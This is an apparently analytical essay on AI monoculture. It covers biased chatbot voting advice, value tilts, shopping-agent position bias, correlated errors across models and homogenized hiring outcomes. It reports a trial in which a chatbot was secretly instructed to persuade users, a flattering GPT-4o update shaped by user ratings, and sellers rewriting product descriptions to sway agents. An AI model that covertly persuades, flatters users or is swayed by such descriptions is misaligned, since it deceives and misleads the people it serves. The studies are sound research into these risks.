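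Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' press release *AP warns* (2025) reports that chatbots giving voting advice put the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first in more than 56% of cases, and one chatbot did so in more than 80%. Dutch News' *Chatbots make "unreliable" voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) gives the shares as 30% for the PVV and 25% for GroenLinks-PvdA. With 15 parties in parliament and the same number of voter profiles for each, the two should have come first about 13% of the time. Some smaller parties almost never came first, even for profiles that matched their views exactly. The authority's later report, *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland*, calls this a "vacuum cleaner effect," in which one party on each side of the political spectrum draws nearly all the voters near it.

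Real voters aren't spread equally among the parties, and forecasters expected these two to win the most seats, so the gap would probably be smaller for the actual electorate. The test also compared the chatbots with an ideal adviser, not with what people would have done on their own.

Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, made both comparisons. They gave Gemini 3 Flash the opinions of 6,022 people who had voted in Germany's 2025 election, covering taxes and social spending, immigration, and climate policy. Each person had also rated how important each issue was. The researchers scored every party by how far it was from the voter:

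mismatch = sum over the three issues of (importance × distance between voter and party)

Political scientists who study Germany supplied the party positions. Gemini recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of voters and the left-wing Die Linke to 2%. Picking the party with the lowest mismatch for each voter would have given about 19% for the AfD and 5% for Die Linke. Gemini's recommendations were therefore tilted, much like those of the chatbots in the Dutch test.

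Even so, just over half of the voters would have got a closer match by following Gemini than from their actual vote. About 12% would have got a worse one, and the rest had already voted for the party it recommended. The average gain was 43% larger for people with the least interest in politics than for those with the most. Advice can help most of the people who take it and still push the national total toward one party. But the gain is measured on only three issues, and someone who agrees with the AfD on immigration may have good reasons not to vote for it.

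### The same values in every conversation

A tilt in values could affect far more conversations than a tilt in voting advice. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among prepared answers to everyday requests, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing. The answers leaned toward traditional or secular values, or toward security or self-expression. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 language models.

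People's choices varied widely in every country and centered on the balanced answers. Nearly all of the models' English answers leaned secular and self-expressive, and only 41% of people's scores fell in the region the models covered. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models gave more traditional answers in Hindi.

The models could give different answers when asked. Sets of four independently drawn answers included a traditional one only 15% of the time on average, but this rose to 60% when the researchers asked for four answers representing diverse values. Users who don't ask for alternatives will mostly see the default answer.

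In *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, Pourdavood (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4 a set of 55 World Values Survey questions, chosen because countries disagree about them. The model's answers were most similar to Germany's, but on most questions they fell outside the range of average answers from the 90 countries compared. An answer outside that range can still be common within a country. If 60% of a country chooses 10 on a ten-point scale and everyone else chooses 5, the average is 8. A model that answers 10 is above that average but agrees with most of the population.

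Pourdavood also turned the questions into requests for personal advice and added a sentence saying which of 12 countries the user was writing from. The model adjusted its tone a little, but the position behind its advice hardly changed. Whether it should have changed is debatable, because a person's country is weak evidence of their own values, and advice fitted to a national average would suit many people badly.

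Neither study measured whether anybody's values changed after talking to a model.

### A trial of hidden persuasion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) measured changes in users' political views in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built their own chatbot platform and paid registered voters in three US states to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. One group's chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot. Eight weeks later, people in one of these two groups each had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

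The hidden arguments moved people by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.49. When the researchers treated one survey question as a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the hidden arguments shifted the vote by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The 95% interval for the smaller shift runs from −1.6 to 3.7, so it could easily be zero. Weekly surveys during the eight weeks showed no detectable effect either.

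Part of the explanation is that the subject seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen any mention of basic income, so the researchers added an economics story and suggested topics to everyone's home page. Even then, 40% of the group never saw a mention. But rarity doesn't explain everything. The instruction raised the share of people who encountered its arguments by 51 percentage points, and adjusting for this by dividing the average effect by that share only doubles it. People whose usual conversations offered more openings had over twice as many persuasive exchanges as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. The mentions were also brief, at a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open argument.

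Users also rated the altered chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it, which gives companies a commercial reason not to make such alterations.

The trial is good evidence that occasional unrequested remarks on one topic do little. It is weaker evidence about a broad tilt in values, which could affect advice on many subjects for years. It also doesn't cover people who ask a chatbot how to vote and so want to be influenced. But they are rare. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, which found that about 0.01% of US conversations with Claude in late September 2026 asked for a voting recommendation.

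Suppose people in a country have a billion chatbot conversations in the week before an election. At that rate, 100,000 would ask for a recommendation. A tilt as large as Gemini's toward the AfD, about ten percentage points, would change 10,000 of those recommendations. If one in ten of the people who received them voted differently as a result, 1,000 votes would change. That many votes would matter only in a very close race, though more people may ask as an election approaches.

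An election result alone can't show whether chatbots changed how people voted. In the Dutch election, D66, a centrist party that the chatbots seldom put first, won the most votes, and both parties the chatbots favored lost seats. But those parties might have lost even more without the chatbots.

### Shopping agents

A shopping agent's choice becomes the purchase unless the buyer steps in. A tilt in the agent therefore changes sales directly, without anyone having to be persuaded.

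Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online store that showed eight products in two rows of four. For each of eight categories, including toothpaste and washing machines, they asked three AI models to choose a good product for a typical person. They made 500 versions of the page for each category, shuffling the products and randomly varying prices, ratings, review counts and labels such as "Sponsored." They then fitted a standard model of consumer choice, in which each feature raises or lowers a product's appeal.

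The fitted model predicts how often each agent would choose each position if all eight products were identical. An unbiased agent would choose each position 12.5% of the time and the bottom row 50% of the time.

| Position | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Equal mix of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row, 1st column | 11% | 37% | 13% | 21% |
| Top row, 2nd column | 27% | 12% | 8% | 16% |
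| Top row, 3rd column | 23% | 12% | 20% | 19% |
| Top row, 4th column | 15% | 12% | 17% | 15% |
| Whole bottom row | 23% | 26% | 41% | 30% |

The last column shows what happens if a third of buyers use each model. The models' biases toward particular columns partly cancel, so the top left position gets 21% of sales instead of the 37% it would get if everyone used GPT-4.1. Their shared bias toward the top row remains. As with pedestrian detectors, using several models helps only where their biases differ.

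These biases can cost buyers money. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving a product from the bottom row to the top offset roughly a doubling of its price. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it offset a price increase of only about 17%. Telling the agents to ignore position didn't help much, and position still mattered when they received a plain text list instead of a web page.

The agents' choices were also concentrated on a few products. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one fitness watch 45% of the time, while the other two models chose it about 25% of the time. If a million buyers switched from Claude to GPT-4.1, the watch's maker would lose about 200,000 sales without changing anything. Updates can also shift sales. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's choices went from favoring the bottom row to favoring the top, and sales in the mock store shifted substantially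 between products.

Sellers can also exploit a shared model, because a product description that sways one copy should sway every buyer's copy. Allouah and colleagues had an AI system rewrite one product's description to appeal to the agents. Three-quarters of the rewrites had no clear effect, but the rest produced large gains, including 23.6 percentage points for a phone case.

Real purchases would probably cluster on the same products less than these did, because every simulated buyer made the same vague request, whereas real people have budgets and favorite brands. Human shoppers also favor products near the top of a page, and the experiment had no human group for comparison. The experiment shows that the agents have strong biases, but not that people would buy better or more varied products without the agents. The models also date from 2025, and their preferences may not have lasted, given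 how much one update changed them.

### The flattering update

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began giving ChatGPT users a new version of GPT-4o that flattered them, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* reported that ChatGPT had 500 million active users. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had noticed a problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

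OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why testing didn't stop the update. Training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably favored agreeable answers. Before the launch, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users, and it did well on measures that included the same kind of ratings. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and trusted the ratings.

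Using similar ratings to train and check the model made this failure hard to catch. People who enjoy flattery rate it highly, so more ratings would only have made the update look better.

Defenders of a shared policy can point out that OpenAI fixed the fault for everyone within days, which no one could do for millions of flattering human advisers. Critics can reply that separate advisers would be very unlikely to all become more flattering in the same week. Neither side can say how much harm the update did, because OpenAI's account includes no estimate of how many people acted differently as a result.

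### From a small rate to a weekly count

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how many of its users show signs of a crisis, in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). Raicu, an internet ethicist at the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, notes that the company's chief executive had recently given its weekly audience as 800 million. Multiplying the two gives large numbers:

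| Possible sign in conversations | Share of weekly users | Users per week |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1,200,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1,200,000 |

Adding the rows would count some people more than once, because one person can show several signs. Multiplying by 52 wouldn't give a yearly total either, since many of the same people may appear week after week.

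The counts also include mistakes. OpenAI compares its detection system to a medical test for a rare disease, which can flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose 400,000 of the 800 million users really show signs of psychosis or mania, and the system catches 80% of them, or 320,000. If it also wrongly flags 3 in every 10,000 of the other users, that adds about 240,000 people, for a total of 560,000. More than 40% of the people in the table's first row would then be there by mistake, and the system would have missed 80,000 people who do show signs.

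Distorted judgment is even harder to count because it is less clear what qualifies. The review criteria in *Who's in Charge?* (2026) include a chatbot giving confident moral judgments where it could have helped users clarify their own values, and users accepting its factual claims without skepticism. A chatbot that firmly tells someone to leave a violent partner might meet the first criterion and still do that person a great deal of good.

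### Why the count isn't the harm

Even a perfect count of people in crisis would include many who would have been in crisis anyway. Some may have turned to ChatGPT because they were already unwell. The harm depends on a comparison:

extra harm = people counted × (rate of bad outcomes with the chatbot − rate without it)

Suppose that 1% of the 1.2 million people who show signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week would need emergency care that week if they had no chatbot. If using one raises the rate to 1.1%, it causes 1,200 extra emergencies. If it lowers the rate to 0.9%, perhaps by persuading people to call a helpline, it prevents 1,200. The weekly count of 1.2 million is the same in both cases, so we can't use it to tell whether chatbots help or harm. But the stakes are high, because a change of a tenth of a percentage point affects more than a thousand people a week.

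The same problem limits what OpenAI can claim for its improvements. It estimates that an update to GPT-5 cut undesirable responses in these areas by 65% to 80%. The estimate measures how well responses followed OpenAI's guidelines, which clinicians had reviewed. The reduction is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many users were better off afterward.

### What would settle the question

AI companies already run most of the necessary experiment when they test a new version on some of their users. They would also need to randomly assign consenting users to versions that differ only in the tilt, keep them on those versions for months, and record what happens outside the chat, such as what they buy, how they say they voted or whether they need medical care. Another group without an assistant would show what people do on their own.

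The experiment would have to be large. For something that about half of people do, such as voting for one of two candidates, a study needs roughly 40,000 people per group for a good chance of detecting a change of one percentage point. Detecting a tenth of a point takes about four million per group, and only companies with very large fleets have that many users. Velez and colleagues had 2,566 people in their main comparison, so they could rule out a large effect of hidden persuasion on votes, but not a smaller one that could still decide a close election.

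Withholding a proven safety improvement from people in crisis would be wrong. But a company that releases an improvement gradually could choose at random who gets it first, and then compare the groups until everyone has it.

Assigning individuals at random would still miss harms that arise only when many people use the same model, such as sellers going out of business because every agent overlooks them. To detect those harms, researchers would need to assign whole regions, with all shopping agents running one model in some regions and several equally good models in others. If prices rose or small sellers disappeared faster in the single-model regions, researchers could attribute the difference to sharing a model and not to AI shopping in general.

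## How alike are the errors of AI models?

Using several AI models instead of one protects people only if the models make different mistakes. Engineers once hoped N-version programming would give ordinary software the same protection. In this method, separate teams write programs from one specification, and a computer runs them all and uses the majority answer. If the programs fail independently, a majority will almost never be wrong at once.

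In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities, working separately, wrote 27 programs that decided from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. In a million random tests, six programs never failed and the worst failed less than 1% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 that independence would predict. Some students had made the same mistakes in geometry. For example, three points on a line can form an angle of 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one program checked for only one of these. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people get them wrong.

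*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents built on 23 models. Forty-eight of the agents' programs passed the entry test. On 429 tests, at least two of these programs failed together, compared with about 115 expected. Many programs drew a circle through three points where the specification required the smallest circle containing them.

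Voting still helped. The average program failed 387 times, while the average group of three failed 131 times. However, one very bad program caused more than half of the individual failures, and without it the average program would have failed about 173 times. Voting removes a mistake that only one of the three programs makes, but not one that two of them share.

### Different models, same wrong answers

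Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared every pair of models on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. For each pair, they took the questions both models got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
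| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

They also had 20 models rate how well resumes fit job descriptions, and compared the models' ratings with their own. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65.

When two models were both wrong, they agreed more often if they came from the same company, by about 7 percentage points on HuggingFace and 2 on Helm. A shared base architecture added about 8 points on HuggingFace. On Helm, agreement was also about 13 points higher when the two models were each one standard deviation more accurate than average. If that pattern holds, buying the best model from each of several companies is a poor way to avoid shared errors.

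Part of the accuracy effect could come from mistakes in the answer key. If the key is wrong, good models give the same correct answer and the leaderboard marks them all wrong. If 3% of the answers in a key are wrong, they would account for about 3 of every 40 apparent errors by a model that scores 60%, but 3 of every 10 by a model that scores 90%.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 contest problems. Unlike in the multiple-choice tests, the stronger models shared fewer failures with other models than the weaker ones did. This may be because a program can be wrong in many more ways than a multiple-choice answer. It's too early to say that better models are becoming more alike in general.

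Failures of programs written by different models were still far from independent. Voting among five programs achieved only 44% of the reliability gain that independent failures would have allowed, and 24% when the same model had written all five. The programs also failed together more often on extreme inputs, such as the largest size a problem permitted, which makes a second model less useful for catching errors in rare cases.

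Shared errors also weaken a panel of AI judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models judged 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 of them. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. By the effective-number formula, the panel was equivalent to 2.18 independent judges.

### Copies of one model

Begin and colleagues had AI agents answer two-choice questions separately and found that errors were more correlated between copies of a model than between models from different families. Across four families of small open models, the average error correlation between copies was 0.679, ranging from 0.59 for Llama to 0.83 for Mistral. At that average, ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The correlation between different families was 0.396, which would make ten agents equivalent to about 2.2.

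In simulated prediction markets where copies of one model bet on the answers, adding copies did not improve accuracy. Markets with 5, 10, 20 and 40 agents were each right between 66% and 70% of the time, and a single agent working alone was right 70% of the time.

The researchers traced much of the correlation to preference training, in which developers adjust a model to favor answers that raters liked better. They compared versions of the same model before and after this step.

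| Model | Correlation before | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Tulu 3, 70 billion parameters | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Princeton's Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.18 | 0.64 |

The last row probably exaggerates the effect, because before preference training that model was right only 54% of the time on two-choice questions, and a model that is mostly guessing makes random errors. The Tulu results are more convincing. They show that preference training makes copies of a model more consistent with each other, but not that it makes rival companies' models more alike. All the questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, so correlations may be lower on other subjects.

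A higher correlation doesn't always mean more shared mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for two deciders with error rates p₁ and p₂ and correlation r:

chance that both err = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1−p₁) × p₂(1−p₂))

Preference training raised the larger Tulu model's accuracy from 68% to 78%. It also raised the correlation between two copies' errors from 0.47 to 0.75, so when at least one copy errs, both are more likely to. But because each copy errs less often, the formula gives a lower chance that both err, down from about 20% to 18%.

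The same formula explains why mixing models from different families may barely reduce the errors they share. Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of models judge whether claims were true, reading each model's judgment from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the judgments, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Suppose two models each err 25% of the time with a correlation of 0.36. They err together 13.0% of the time. Replacing one with a model from another family might lower the correlation to 0.26, but if the new model errs 30% of the time, the pair still errs together 12.7% of the time.

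### Forecasts of real events

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared three companies' models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on 568 questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast events. Each model gave a probability that an event would happen, and its error was that probability minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). The correlation between models' errors averaged 0.77, and it barely changed after Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

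The correlation of 0.77 overstates how alike the models are, because every forecaster's error includes the same outcome. If two forecasters independently picked random numbers around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points, for events that happen half the time, their errors would still have a correlation of 0.86. The outcome would contribute a variance of 0.25 to both errors and each forecaster's own noise would add only 0.04, which gives a correlation of 0.25/0.29. Spiro contrasts the models' 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 reported for human forecasters, but those came from different questions. A fairer test would look separately at events that happened and events that didn't, and include individual human forecasters in both groups.

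Spiro also checked whether people had absorbed the models' errors, using 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022 and comparing the crowd's forecast shortly before the launch with its forecast from February 2023 or later. The crowd moved toward the models' forecasts, but it also moved toward the truth, as forecasters do when news arrives. After accounting for the movement toward the truth, Spiro estimated that the crowd had moved about 2% of the way toward the models, with a 95% interval from −3% to 7%.

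The test showed no clear sign of influence, but it had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. It also covered a period when few people had used a chatbot for long, and the models whose influence it measured didn't exist yet. Metaculus forecasters were much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to defer to them. People who know less about a subject might defer more.

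Another of Spiro's results suggests that the influence ran from people to models. Before ChatGPT, the crowd overestimated the likelihood of events on largely the same topics as the models did, with a correlation of 0.87. Models could have learned these biases from human writing. But the comparison covers only five topics, and it has the same problem with shared outcomes. If unusually few of the expected technologies arrived, both the crowd and the models would look too optimistic about technology.

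### How difficulty produces agreement

Some of the agreement in all these studies comes from the questions. For example, two models with nothing in common might each answer 1,000 four-choice questions, getting 5% of the 900 easy ones wrong and 80% of the 100 hard ones, for an overall error rate of 12.5%. Each hard question has one tempting wrong answer. When a model gets a hard question wrong, it picks the tempting answer 75% of the time and is equally likely to pick either of the other two wrong answers the rest of the time. On easy questions, errors are spread evenly over the three wrong answers.

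| | Expected from the error rate alone | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Questions both models get wrong | 15.6 | 66.3 |
| Questions with the same wrong answer | 5.2 | 38.8 |
| Agreement when both are wrong | 33% | 58% |

The two models give the same wrong answer more than seven times as often as expected from their error rates. When both are wrong, they agree at a rate close to the 60% found on Helm. Neither model copied the other, and they did not learn from the same data.

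Jo and colleagues tested how much of the agreement on real leaderboards difficulty could explain. They used item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams:

chance of a correct answer = Φ(a × ability + d)

Here d is higher for easier items, a measures how sharply an item separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ turns the result into a probability. The researchers treated every answer choice as an item, so that a tempting wrong answer counted as difficult to reject. When they ignored differences in difficulty, the models on Helm looked strongly correlated. Accounting for those differences removed most of the correlation, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

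This doesn't prove that the models are independent, because the researchers inferred difficulty from the models' own answers instead of measuring it separately. If every model has learned the same false belief from the internet, the questions affected by that belief will look difficult.

In a second experiment, the researchers analyzed only OpenAI's models, which probably have a good deal in common, and found almost no excess correlation. As they added other companies' models, OpenAI's began to look correlated, because the added models correctly answered some questions that had seemed hard. Likewise, among 57 simple models that predicted people's incomes, models of one type looked unrelated until the researchers added other types. Shared errors are therefore hardest to detect when every available model makes them.

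A flexible enough baseline can explain away any agreement. Jo and colleagues prove this for models whose answers are either right or wrong. For every pattern of successes and failures, one can imagine a type of question that always produces it. Once the type is known, the outcome is certain, so no correlation remains to explain. Even copies of the same model can look independent under a suitable baseline. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined rough numerical estimates and found an error correlation of 0.906 between answers from the same model and 0.591 between answers from different models. But when it measured each answer against the average for its question and run, the correlation between copies was close to zero. The near-zero figure is correct, but subtracting the average removes the mistake that all the copies share and leaves only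 the randomness in drawing each answer.

Jo and colleagues recommend that analysts decide in advance what a baseline should explain, try several reasonable ones, and investigate when the results differ. When they did this for the HuggingFace leaderboard, they found that models clustered by developer and model family rather than by skill in particular subjects, and they conclude that some of the agreement there is real monoculture. On the Helm leaderboard, the models varied too little to tell.

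I think this criticism weakens the headline numbers more than the worry behind them.

When nine judges are all wrong about the same 51 items, they offer no protection on those items, whether the cause is shared training or the difficulty of the questions. Different training can remove a shared false belief but can't make a hard question easy, so the cause matters mainly for choosing a remedy.

### Training models to err differently

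*Monoculture Robust Learning* proves two theorems about training several accurate models on one dataset so that they rarely all fail the same person. The first gives a lower bound on the data needed when the dataset might contain nobody like that person. If γ is the highest acceptable chance that every model fails them, the data needed can grow with log(1/γ), whatever the training method. Cutting that chance from 1% to 0.01% would then take twice as much data.

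The second theorem is more hopeful, and concerns mistakes that come from chance in training. It needs a training method whose result for any given person depends mostly on its random starting numbers and hardly at all on which sample of data it received. Let ρ be the largest chance that the result changes when the sample changes but the starting numbers stay the same. Let q be the chance that one trained model gets the person wrong, which must be below one half. If a developer trains k models on one dataset with fresh starting numbers each time, then

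chance that all k models fail the person ≤ (2q + √ρ)^k

This holds for at least a share 1 − √ρ of possible datasets. A method that gives stable results can still produce varied models, because if the data hardly matters, the starting numbers determine most mistakes. New starting numbers then give the person a nearly independent chance of avoiding a mistake.

With q at 10% and ρ at 1%, the bound for five models is 0.3^5, or about 0.24%, but it holds for only 90% of datasets. In the other 10%, all five models might fail the person, so under the theorem the overall risk could still be as high as that of a single model. Lowering ρ shrinks that 10% but takes much more data. When only a few models are needed, the paper recommends dividing the data among them instead, which makes their mistakes independent but gives each model less to learn from.

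These results cover yes-or-no classification, and nobody has shown that they carry over to language models. Dividing the data would be expensive for companies that already train on much of the internet, and every part would still contain any misconception that appears throughout the data.

People can reduce shared errors without training new models by choosing carefully among existing ones. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well each pair's answers compressed together. Texts that share patterns take less space when compressed together, so poor compression suggests that two models write differently. Pairs whose answers compressed poorly shared somewhat fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated tests. Groups of five models chosen for this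 difference gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable groups.

Giving copies of a model different instructions can also make their errors less alike. When Begin and colleagues assigned ten copies separate roles, such as skeptic or domain expert, the error correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.44 with no clear change in accuracy. At that correlation, the ten copies together are still worth only about two independent forecasters.

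### How much agreement is too much

An organization choosing between one model and several can test the realistic options on the same cases and count how often the decision-makers in each option fail together. The options should include one shared model, the best available mix of models, and several people who judge each case separately. Using the same cases keeps differences in difficulty from favoring one option, and the organization doesn't need to define perfect independence to make the comparison.

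Suppose two copies of a model err on the same 100 of 1,000 cases. Replacing one copy with a different model that errs on 120 cases, including 60 of those 100, adds 20 errors in total but reduces joint failures by 40. The mixed pair is better if the extra harm from each joint failure is more than half the harm of an ordinary error. That could easily be true when the second model is there to catch a dangerous mistake by the first, but not when each error is a small overcharge to a different customer.

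Measuring how often models fail together requires many test cases that resemble those the models will handle in use. If two systems fail together once in 10,000 cases, a test with 12,032 questions, like HuggingFace's, would contain about one such failure. Estimating the rate to within about 20% either way would take roughly a million cases. Most organizations could not have several people judge that many, so they would need to concentrate on cases where failure is likely and then weight the results by how often such cases occur.

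## Does shared hiring software reject the same people everywhere?

To study how often different systems fail the same people, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, defined outcome homogenization as the extent to which the same people get the same result from different deployments. They measure it with a ratio:

homogenization = share of people whom every system fails ÷ share expected if the systems failed independently

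If two programs each wrongly reject 10% of applicants and their errors are independent, we would expect both to wrongly reject the same 1%. If the actual overlap is 3%, the ratio of actual to expected overlap is 3. A ratio of 1 means no more overlap than chance would produce. The ratio doesn't show how many people are affected, because its maximum depends on how often the programs wrongly reject people. Two programs that wrongly reject exactly the same people have a ratio of 10 if each wrongly rejects 10% of applicants, but only 2 if each wrongly rejects half.

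### Shared data and shared models

The researchers expected systems built from the same parts to fail the same people, and they first tested the effect of sharing training data. Using US census records, they trained one model to predict whether a person had a job, another to predict their income relative to the poverty line, and a third to predict whether they had health insurance. In some trials all three models learned from the same sample of people, and in others each had its own sample of the same size.

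Training models on the same sample generally raised homogenization across three datasets and four types of model, but hardly changed error rates. The difference shrank with larger samples, because large random samples from the same population are similar. The homogenization ratio was higher for individuals than for racial groups, where it stayed near 1, so an audit that only compared groups would have missed most of the overlap.

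Sharing a model had mixed effects on whether systems failed the same people. The researchers trained systems to spot earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. Some started from CLIP, a large image model that developers adapt to many tasks, and others learned from the celebrity photographs alone. Contrary to the prediction, the systems without a shared model failed on the same people more often. The researchers suspect that those systems had all picked up quirks of the celebrity photographs, and that CLIP's much broader training protected against this. In tests with a shared language model, the systems that changed it least had the most homogeneous outcomes, as predicted. Those tests used different texts for each task, so the researchers could compare outcomes only for groups, not for individuals.

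### Commercial systems that fail on the same cases

Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, looked for the same pattern in commercial products. They used data from an earlier audit, which tested three companies' systems on each of three tasks: reading emotions in faces, recognizing spoken commands, and judging whether a text is positive or negative. The systems came from companies including Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Across the eleven datasets, the share of cases that all three systems got wrong ranged from 0.2% to 18.1%. The expected figure in the table is the product of the three systems' error rates.

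| Dataset and task | Best system's error rate | All three expected to fail | All three failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXPW, faces | 27.2% | 3.6% | 18.1% |
| DIGIT, speech | 21.7% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| WAIMAI, text | 11.0% | 0.3% | 6.5% |
| AMNIST, speech | 1.5% | 0.001% | 0.2% |

Updates did little for the cases that every system got wrong. When one company's system improved, cases that both rivals also got wrong made up 27% of the errors it could have fixed, but only about 10% of those it did fix. Between 2020 and 2021, Amazon's system began to correctly classify 78 WAIMAI texts that all three systems had got wrong. It also began to fail on 78 others that both rivals already got wrong, so the number of texts that all three got wrong didn't change.

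These companies built their systems separately, so the audit is better evidence that separate systems fail on the same cases than that sharing a system makes this worse. Some cases are harder than others, but Toups and colleagues chose not to adjust for this because what is hard for one kind of model or person may be easy for another. They also compared AI models with board-certified dermatologists on images of skin disease. The dermatologists' outcomes were even more homogeneous than the models', but only the models' outcomes were more homogeneous for darker skin than for lighter skin.

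### Four million job applications

The best evidence on hiring comes from *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), which uses records from a company called pymetrics. The records cover 4,197,168 job applications that 3,372,132 people made to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

Applicants to these employers played 12 or 16 short online games that measured traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each employer, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The model gave each applicant a score from 0 to 1 and recommended those who scored above 0.5. On average, the models did not recommend 41.8% of applications.

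The researchers assume that applicants who were "not recommended" were rejected. This is reasonable for positions that drew 2,404 applications on average, since no recruiter could read them all. But they cite research on smaller pools in which recruiters shortlisted between 18% and 31% of the applicants ranked in the bottom half. If each employer here had considered even a fifth of the applicants its model didn't recommend, only about one in nine people with ten negative recommendations would have gone unread everywhere.

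### The four-fifths rule

US regulators use a rule of thumb to decide which hiring procedures deserve a closer look:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

A ratio of selection rates below four-fifths (0.8) suggests adverse impact if the gap between the rates is also unlikely to be due to chance. Suppose an employer selects 60 of 100 White applicants and 40 of 100 Black applicants. The ratio is 0.67, and the gap is 2.8 times its typical chance variation, above the usual threshold of 1.96. If the employer instead selected 6 of 10 and 4 of 10, the ratio would be the same, but the gap would be only 0.9 times its typical chance variation, so the test would not flag it.

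Researchers at pymetrics had earlier pooled all the company's applications and found no group below 0.8. Bommasani and colleagues replicated this finding with pooled data but got a different result when they tested each position separately.

| Group | Recommended, all positions pooled | Ratio to White rate | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 47 (5.3%) |
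| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 82 (10.6%) |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 6 (0.8%) |
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 4 (0.5%) |

Pooling results across positions can hide a racial gap at one of them, because selection rates differ by position. Suppose two positions each draw 500 White and 500 Black applicants. The first selects 60% of the White applicants and 40% of the Black applicants, while the second selects 50% and 60%. The ratio of the Black selection rate to the White selection rate is 0.67 at the first position, but the pooled rates are 50% and 55%, a ratio of 0.91.

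Testing hundreds of positions will also flag some by chance. The researchers corrected for this with a method that limits the expected share of false alarms among flagged positions to 5%. Without the correction, 17.6% of positions would have shown adverse impact against Black applicants instead of 10.6%. The remaining 82 positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants, partly because the test detects a gap more easily where many people apply. If the software had recommended Black applicants for these positions at the same rate as the most selected group, 11,513 more of their applications would have got through.

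About 60% of applicants have no recorded race, partly because employers could decide whether pymetrics was allowed to ask. The researchers didn't try to guess the missing data, and they left out positions with fewer than 30 applicants who had reported their race. They expect their count of affected applications to be too low as a result, and it very likely is. The percentage of affected positions could be too high or too low, because employers who let pymetrics ask about race may differ from those who didn't.

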